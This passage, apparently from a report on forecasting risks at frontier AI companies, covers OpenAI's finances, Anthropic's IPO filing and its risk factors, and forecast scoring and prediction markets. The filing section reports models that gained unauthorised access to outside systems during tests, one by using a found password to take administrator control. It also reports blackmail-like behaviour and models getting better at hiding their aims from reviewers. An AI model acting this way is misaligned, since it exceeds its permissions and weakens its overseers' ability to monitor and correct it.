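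OpenAI's partners may be less able and less willing to rescue it. A crash in AI shares would hurt their finances at the same time as OpenAI's. They also have less reason to help now that Anthropic is such a large customer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which Rijo reports cost it significantly more than long-term ones. While demand is that strong, a supplier that lost OpenAI could probably sell much of the capacity to Anthropic. A rescue therefore seems most likely if OpenAI's trouble is moderate, and least likely if the trouble is severe and limited to OpenAI, or if it affects the whole industry.

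A rescue could also change the company almost as much as a failure would. If Microsoft took control in return for new money, customers could keep using ChatGPT while existing shareholders lost most of their stake. An investor should therefore replace "OpenAI fails" with separate entries for closure, a forced sale, and the cancellation of a large part of its computing contracts. The argument about partners is a reason to lower the probability of closure and raise the other two.

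## The risk lists that companies file

Outsiders know OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks and interviews. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must publish its accounts and a list of its risks. Anthropic did this on 26 October 2026, when it filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing contains the longest public risk list for a frontier AI company.

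CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's risk list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in the list, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Meta filed in 2012, when it was still called Facebook and such lists were generally shorter.

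### What Anthropic lists

The table gives a sample of the risks, taken from Mills, Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Subject | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Computing supply | Anthropic buys too little computing power, as it has before, or buys too much and pays for idle equipment |
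| Contracts and debt | Customers cut their usage quickly while Anthropic still owes its suppliers minimum payments |
| Control of its models | Models get better at hiding their aims, and act faster than human reviewers can follow |
| Catastrophe | An AI disaster does more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover |
| Misuse | Criminals use the models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure |
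| Politics | The dispute with the Pentagon puts off customers, or the government nationalises the company |
| Key people | Dario Amodei's reputation suffers |
| Governance | An unusual share structure leaves ordinary shareholders with little control |

None of these items has a probability, a deadline or a resolution rule. The first row includes both buying too little computing power and buying too much. Anthropic can hardly do both at the same time, so a reader can infer little about an item's likelihood from its presence on the list.

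Anthropic explains how some of the risks are connected. Mills describes a chain in which the company fails to meet certain obligations, which triggers defaults on other agreements. Lenders can then demand early repayment, and Anthropic may lose access to the computers it needs to earn the money to repay them. An analyst could draw this as an event tree almost directly from the text, but would still have to assign a probability to each branch.

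A forecaster can also use the governance pages to assess one of the investor's entries, a change of chief executive. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to whom the trust appoints than to what outside shareholders want.

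Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity, the worst item on the list, at between 10% and 25%. The filing doesn't include this estimate. The estimate has no deadline, so it can't be used directly in a list for 2027. If the risk is constant, the range is equivalent to between 0.5% and 1.4% a year if it covers the next 20 years, or between 2.1% and 5.6% a year if it covers the next five.

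### Why the law produces long lists

The SEC's disclosure rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Human extinction could therefore be material even at a very low probability. This test resembles the expected loss that the investor used to rank entries, except that the company doesn't have to publish its estimate of either the probability or the size.

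Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to list too many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement left out a material fact, and the company has very few defences. If one extra paragraph lowers the chance of losing a $10 billion claim by one in 100,000, it is worth $100,000 to the company and costs almost nothing to write. The same reasoning applies to thousands of other paragraphs, so the length of a list is weak evidence of danger.

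US law also protects many forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Congress passed that protection in 1995 and excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. But courts had already developed a similar doctrine, so specific warnings still help a company like Anthropic defend itself.

Warnings can also create liability. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had warned that users' data could be misused when it already had been. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose past incidents as facts. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model found a password, gained administrator access and changed system settings. A forecaster can count incidents like these towards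 a base rate, which makes them more useful than warnings about what could happen.

The order of the list isn't a ranking either. The SEC asks companies to group related risks under headings and put generic ones at the end, but it doesn't ask them to start with the most likely. The European Union's 2017 prospectus regulation did require companies to put the most material risks first within each category. It also allowed them to grade each risk low, medium or high, but even those grades would be too vague to score.

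In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage very long lists by requiring a summary whenever the risks take up more than 15 pages. Anthropic's list is six times that length. According to CBS News, Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

### Three amendments in three weeks

Anthropic amended the filing three times before it sold any shares.

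| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Form S-1 | 26 October | |
| Amendment 1 | 2 November | Third-quarter accounts, a total for computing commitments, and a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" meet a safety threshold |
| Amendment 2 | 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold |
| Amendment 3 | 17 November | A price range of $70 to $78 a share and an offer of 825 million shares |

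The first amendment put the total of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, a figure the October version had left blank. Mills had estimated $750 billion for computing, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Some of the difference may come from deals signed in October. Rijo reports that the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions. Anyone who used either estimate to judge the risk of a funding shortfall would have started with obligations that were at least $95 billion too low.

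The safety threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The October text already warned of the danger in general terms. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. A week later the warning was about a specific event that might be close, and eight days after that Anthropic announced that the event had happened.

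Between those two amendments, the independent evaluator METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept confidential could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders estimating the chance that Anthropic would meet the threshold had less evidence than either organisation.

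Whether the threshold counts as met depends on the resolution rule. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Zinner points out that Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, one day earlier, and that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. On 10 November, an entry that read "Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold" would have come true, but one that read "a released model meets the threshold" would not.

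This event could also both help and harm the company, making some of the investor's entries less likely and others more likely. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. Faster research should therefore lower the chance that Anthropic loses its technical lead. But Anthropic also warns that its models may advance faster than its safety measures, which would make a security incident or hostile government action more likely.

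Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) implied that the offering would raise between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion, but it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The 93 pages of risks evidently did not deter buyers, perhaps because they had already heard about most of those risks.

### Whether such lists predict anything

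Most of the research uses annual reports, in which the SEC has required risk sections since 2005. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied reports from the rule's first years, 2005 to 2008, and counted words connected with five kinds of risk, including financial, legal and tax risk. Companies that already looked riskier wrote more, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Companies that wrote more than expected also tended to have more volatile share prices afterwards. The length of a risk section therefore carries some information when researchers compare many companies that follow the same rules.

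Some types of risk in these lists are more informative than others. Yang Bao and Anindya Datta (2014) used software to sort the risks in annual reports into types, then looked at how volatile each company's shares were after publication. About two-thirds of the types had no significant effect. Three types, all concerning the wider economy or access to funding, were followed by higher volatility, while five company-specific types were followed by lower volatility, possibly because the disclosures reduced uncertainty that investors already had.

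Companies also reuse a lot of text. Travis Dyer and colleagues (2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and that new disclosure requirements, including the one for risk factors, explained most of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive and used more boilerplate, which is standard wording that could appear in any company's report. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues (2016) measured how specific risk sections were by counting names, places, dates and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific ones. By that standard, Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google deserves more attention than its warnings about competition.

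The largest effect comes from changes in wording. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each annual and quarterly report that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier. It then tested a strategy of buying shares in the companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most. Based on whole reports, the strategy would have earned roughly 0.3% to 0.6% a month more than the shares' ordinary risks would explain. Based only on the risk section, it would have earned 1.88% a month more, or over 22% a year. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had not compared the versions. The changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

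That result is less useful for a single company, because the 1.88% is an average difference between two large groups of companies, and one technology company's shares can easily move by 10% in a month. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published patterns of this kind and found that the returns were on average 58% lower after publication. Software can now compare two filings in seconds, so this pattern has probably weakened too. Anthropic also made its November changes during an offering, partly to bring the accounts up to date, whereas the 1.88% comes from comparing routine reports a year apart.

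Newer studies use language models to read the text. Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 to analyse transcripts of companies' earnings calls from 2018 to 2023. They asked it either to summarise what the company had said about political, climate and AI risks or to assess those risks itself. The summaries and assessments both predicted share price volatility better than counts of risk-related phrases did, and the assessments predicted it best. The assessments could draw on information from the model's training, so some of the useful information came from outside the transcripts.

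For someone making a risk list, volatility and returns are only indirect evidence. A study could show that long lists precede volatile share prices without showing whether the listed events happened. Checking that would require giving thousands of old warnings deadlines and rules for deciding whether they came true, and most are too vague for that.

### Two readings of Anthropic's list

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", and it is candid compared with what other companies file. In it, Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Nolan notes that Anthropic also admits its ability to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend, may decline as the models get better at concealment.

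Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats most problems with its models' aims as ordinary technical faults. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Events before the filing give this reading some support. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI risk on 8 September, and that the head of its alignment science team agreed with him the next day.

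The two readings differ partly because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what its own staff believe. Anthropic is candid about what its models have already done, but Mowshowitz has the better case on how likely a catastrophe is, because "could pose" is true whether the risk is one in a million or 25%, the top of Amodei's range.

Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the list says little about risks to people other than investors. The law doesn't require Anthropic to list harms that would cost its shareholders nothing. A forecaster should still look for them, because public anger about them could later lead to a sales ban or a new tax on the company.

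### Turning a filing into entries

The investor can use the filing to find events that are missing from the list. For example, the chain of defaults could become the entry "by the end of 2027, Anthropic reports that it missed a minimum payment on a computing contract". The filing helps the investor word the entry and see which other entries should become more likely if the event happens. The investor has to estimate the event's probability from other sources, such as the default rates of comparable borrowers, adjusted for Anthropic's cash and its unusually large commitments.

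The investor can't work out from the list how much probability to leave for the residual entry. Companies commonly add that risks they don't yet know about may also harm them, which amounts to a residual entry without a number. They also keep some information secret. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A prospectus is even less likely to include such details, since rivals can read it. The list also leaves out good surprises, because the SEC's rule for the risk section covers only what makes the shares risky.

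The investor should save all four versions and compare each new annual report with the one before. A new paragraph is a good reason to recheck the entry's probability, especially if it includes a date or an amount, or changes "may" to "have". The paragraph doesn't prove that the risk has grown, since a lawyer may have added it after another company was sued.

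## Forecasts by people and how they are scored

Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings can never turn out right or wrong, because no warning has both a probability and a deadline. If a forecast has both, anyone can score it after the deadline. Researchers have scored such forecasts about world politics, AI benchmarks and, in a few cases, the revenue of frontier AI companies.

### What a 10% forecast can score

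The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
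|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the event happens, a forecaster who wrote 1% has a Brier score about a fifth worse than one who wrote 10%, but a log score twice as bad. A forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad log score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) recommends log scoring for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss them. The same argument applies to a funding shortfall that would destroy 70% of a company's value.

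Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance. If they write 20%, their expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Writing 10% or 30% raises it to 0.17. In general, for a belief *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. With the log score, the same person's expected score is 0.500 if they write 20%, 0.545 if they write 10% and 0.526 if they write 30%.

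Some sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. If the score were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the square of that gap, someone who believes 20% would do best by writing 0%. Most entries on a company's risk list are below 50%, so that rule would reward forecasters for putting 0% on most of the list. Even a proper score won't encourage honesty in a forecaster who cares more about attention than about scoring well.

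### Calibration is only half of the score

The average Brier score over many forecasts is the sum of two parts, calibration and refinement. A scorer computes both after grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and *o*, the share of the group's events that happened. Refinement is the average of *o*(1 − *o*). Refinement is low when the forecaster has sorted events into groups where nearly all or nearly none happen.

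Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 20 happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for everything | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 60% for 20 events, of which 12 happen; 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Carla | The same groups as Ben, but 80% and 10% | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.128 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which danger to prepare for, and Carla beats her despite being overconfident. An investor who wants to rank risks should therefore care about refinement at least as much as calibration, and one who multiplies the probabilities by losses needs both.

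### Why one list is too short to check

If a list gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, but the true chance of each is 20%, the list understates every risk by half. Two or fewer of the events will still happen about 68% of the time, and even two would not be surprising, because the listed probabilities imply an average of one.

Suppose a checker wants no more than a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate list. With an accurate list, three or more events happen about 7% of the time, so the checker should reject only if at least four happen. With the bad list, that happens only 12% of the time. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of catching the error requires about 70 independent entries. With 70, the checker would reject the list if 12 or more events happened. This rule would reject an accurate list 4% of the time and the bad one 77% of the time.

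Entries that share a common cause increase the required sample further. In the earlier example of a market crash, the correlation between a funding shortfall and hostile government action is about 0.08. A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of related entries on each list and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If all ten entries on each list were correlated at 0.08, the required sample would rise from 70 to about 120.

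State of AI Report's *Predictions* is an unusually long public record of this kind. Its writers publish up to ten AI predictions a year and later grade them, giving half credit for partial hits. From 2018 to 2025 they scored 57% on 69 predictions, with yearly scores ranging from 44% to 75%. With about nine predictions a year and a constant 57% chance of success, luck alone would typically move a year's score by around 16 points, so the record is not good evidence that the writers' skill varied from year to year. The predictions also lack probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the writers thought the ones that missed were unlikely.

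Even 64 questions can be too few to show whether forecasts are biased. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The experiment on training forecasters could detect a modest benefit because it compared large groups on the same questions.

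### Getting more evidence from each list

Pooling lists helps much more when it adds events than when it adds people. If a hundred people forecast whether OpenAI's chief executive will leave in 2027, one outcome determines all their scores. Those scores can show who came closest, but not whether forecasters in general give such departures too little probability. Testing that requires lists for several companies over several years. Five entries a year for each of five companies would supply 75 in three years, though a crash could affect many of them at once.

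Forecasters can also give each entry several horizons, such as six months, one year and three years. The shorter horizons give results sooner, but they add less evidence than unrelated forecasts would, because an event that happens by June has also happened by December. Forecasters can check whether their probabilities for different horizons are consistent without waiting for any results. At a constant risk, for example, a 20% chance over five years implies 67% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started at 10% or more usually raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods.

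Revised forecasts can also be scored. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in January and a 30% chance in June, and it happens in October, the revision improves the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.49. If the event doesn't happen, the revision worsens the score from 0.01 to 0.09. The scorer also needs to allow for the shorter time left in June. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate learning from noise.

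A forecaster's score is also hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with. Suppose the investor gives five risks probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15%, 8% and 5%, and a rival simply writes 0% for each. The rival gets the better Brier score if nothing happens, or if the funding shortfall (5%) is the only event. If the investor's probabilities are exactly right and the events are independent, the rival wins in 47% of years, although the investor would have the better score over many years.

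Forecasters find simple rules hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on global risks for 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who had unusually good records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Individuals did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suits these rules.

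The exceptions were in AI. Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. On that question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a log score of 3.8, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 2.5.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The longest scored record comes from questions that Philip Tetlock put to forecasters. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 forecasters also judged whether particular borders would change. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all these forecasts. The table gives the 25-year results.

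| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happened | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score for always forecasting 0% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score for always forecasting the actual frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score of non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups scored better than a forecast that gave every case the actual frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated. Across all three horizons, nearly all of the specialists' advantage was in refinement, meaning that they were better at picking out which countries would go nuclear.

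On borders, specialists did no better than other educated people. Tetlock and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are much less clear. The same is probably true of forecasts about AI companies. People who know the industry should be better than others at judging whether a data centre will open on time, but perhaps not at judging whether a board will dismiss its chief executive. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of political leader.

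Some of the results rest on limited data. Every declaration of nuclear status came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the study is weak support for forecasting a company whose revenue can more than double in a quarter.

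A single disaster could also have reversed the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and everyone else put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If war had broken out in that time, their average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Nobody knows whether the specialists' estimate was better or they were just lucky. Similarly, analysts who give a low probability to the collapse of an AI company will look better than their colleagues for as long as the company survives.

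### Forecasts about AI companies

The best source of direct evidence on AI companies is a survey by the website AI Digest. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that 421 people made forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened by the end of 2025. The questions about companies covered revenue and the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models.

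| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
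| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level from medium to high | 40% | Void |

On the three risk questions with an answer, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The persuasion question can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025, which is a risk for any entry that depends on a company's own definitions.

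The revenue miss is more striking. It was partly due to an old starting figure, since AI Digest gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so even people with up-to-date figures would probably have guessed far too low.

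Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They did well on some technical questions: their median forecast for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they did not foresee how much customers would pay for the models. An investor who had listed only technical breakthroughs and accidents would also have missed this growth in revenue, the largest change of the year. The survey question combined three companies' revenue, so even a perfect answer would not have shown which company was gaining on the others.

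Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 57.7% of 111 ranges contained it. All 111 people were forecasting the same number, so one surprising year, rather than general overconfidence, could account for the whole shortfall. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, an average of about 77% of ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% it should have been.

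The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round held in November and December 2025, which included two questions about companies. One was about the value per employee of top AI companies, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and a 25% chance to $21 million or more.

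The forecasts for 2026 are only now resolving, but the upper end of that range already looks low. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025 and at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. If OpenAI is typical, top companies would have had to increase their staff by about 70% to keep the figure below $21 million.

The other company question was when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median forecast in all three groups was a 5% chance by the end of 2027. It reached 50% at the end of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. A forecaster could use these answers as list entries at several time horizons.

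The panel's forecasts can go out of date quickly. On a test of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the panel had revisited a first-round question for the first time. The institute can eventually score both the original answers and the revisions.

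In October 2025, 141 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) put the chance of this happening in 2027 at 54%. The question is still open, but 54% now looks too low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and growth of about 12% a quarter would be enough to bring its 2027 revenue to $100 billion.

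### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research. It gives dates and figures but few probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the pace of actual progress with the scenario's timeline. A pace of 1 means that events arrived on schedule, and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast.

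Overall, they found that the real world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June.

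The overall grade depends on how the graders combined the results. The 65% figure comes from weighting each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the authors did not want that topic to dominate. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the weights after seeing the results. They also graded their own qualitative predictions, and admitted that one successful group had been easy because those predictions were already true when published.

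For 2026, the scenario predicts that its leading company, OpenBrain, will have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI has slightly less revenue, at $50 billion, and half the valuation, at $1.25 trillion. But Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI, about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Whether the revenue prediction came true therefore depends on which company counts as OpenBrain. The authors used OpenAI's figures for 2025, when the choice hardly mattered.

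### Mallaby's warning about OpenAI

In January 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote a New York Times essay about OpenAI's finances. Its central prediction, quoted by Futurism, was that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months." According to Newser's *OpenAI May Be Doomed, but Not the AI Business* (2026), Mallaby thought AI itself had solid commercial prospects, but that OpenAI might use up its cash before enough users came to depend on AI and pay for it.

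The essay appeared by 15 January, so the deadline is around the middle of July 2027. When it appeared, OpenAI had raised about $64 billion and was looking for another $100 billion, according to Fortune (2026). "Runs out of money" could mean several things, and each would need its own resolution rule.

| Possible rule, with a deadline of mid-July 2027 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI files for bankruptcy or misses a debt payment | Has not happened |
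| OpenAI raises money at under half its last valuation | Has not happened; the latest round is at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March |
| Another company takes control of OpenAI | Has not happened |
| OpenAI's cash falls below three months of spending | Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish regular accounts |

So far the prediction has not come true under any rule that outsiders can check. OpenAI's funding round closed at $122 billion in March, more than it had been seeking in January. Peers, in *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021*, stresses that this total was commitments, so some of the cash may have come later. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later.

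OpenAI's weakness is its spending. Fortune reports a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, the $122 billion funding round would cover about nine quarters of losses. This is only a rough guide, since operating losses include some non-cash costs and exclude spending on equipment. In HSBC's model, which runs to 2030, OpenAI needed far more money than one such round would provide.

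Mallaby's worry about investors also looks better founded than it did in March. *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried in September to go public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, which would have raised about $30 billion. The plan fell through, and OpenAI is now struggling to raise $20 billion privately. Blakeley calls this the first time it has had trouble raising money. OpenAI can still cut its spending or accept a lower valuation, so bankruptcy by July seems unlikely, and a sale of control or a rescue on harsh terms seems more plausible.

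Even a perfect resolution rule would not settle what probability Mallaby meant by "could". If OpenAI survives, his Brier score would be 0.01 if he meant 10% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. Suppose he meant 50%, with the risk spread evenly over the 18 months. By early December, with no failure and a little over seven months left, the probability should have fallen to about 25%, before taking any news into account. Mallaby gave none of these numbers, so any score would partly measure the scorer's guess about what he meant.

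The deadline has also moved. In July 2026, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke* introduced an interview with Mallaby by saying he believed there was "a real chance" of OpenAI running out of money within the next 18 months, which means by January 2028. Mallaby may have had good reasons to renew the warning, and the wording may be the interviewer's, but a scorer should treat it as a second forecast. If OpenAI collapsed in September 2027, the forecast made in July would be right and the one made in January would be wrong, but many people would remember only that Mallaby had predicted the collapse.

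Hindsight makes the problem of vague wording worse. Suppose Microsoft rescues OpenAI in the spring of 2027 in return for control. Mallaby's supporters could reasonably say he was right, since OpenAI would have failed without the rescue, and his critics could reply that OpenAI never missed a payment. Tetlock and colleagues had similar disputes about India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until after its tests in 1998. They use a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. "OpenAI runs out of money" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a rescue counts.

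They also checked how much the arguable cases mattered by changing the answers and recalculating the scores. Counting India as a declared nuclear power from the start of the period did not visibly change the average five-year scores. Counting a change to the border between China and India raised the 25-year Brier score for borders from 0.15 to 0.17. One disputed answer rarely changes the result when there are dozens of questions, but it determines the result of a single prediction like Mallaby's.

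Forecasts can be misread even before their outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel, after readers found an error about a survey question framed as a prediction of other people's judgments. An answer to that kind of question isn't the respondent's own probability for the event.

Some forecasts about OpenAI are more tightly defined. Good Judgment Open's question *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* counts an ordinary listing, a direct listing or a merger with a listed shell company, but not trading in tokens or derivatives. The listing has been put off until next year, so the answer will almost certainly be no. FutureSearch gives a median listing date of October 2027 and an average valuation of $1.34 trillion after the listing. That average depends on a 38% chance that OpenAI first releases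 a model far ahead of its rivals, although asking for that chance directly produced 28%. Anyone can score the date and the valuation, but scoring the 38% will require a definition of "far ahead".

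## Prediction market prices on company events

In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading contracts. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens before a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average, so they expect to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. This trading moves the price until buyers and sellers balance, and people read a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance.

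Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold offer bets on AI companies. A US financial regulator supervises Kalshi, whose customers trade under their own names. Polymarket's customers trade under pseudonyms and settle their bets on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Manifold uses play money.

| Event | Example | Site |
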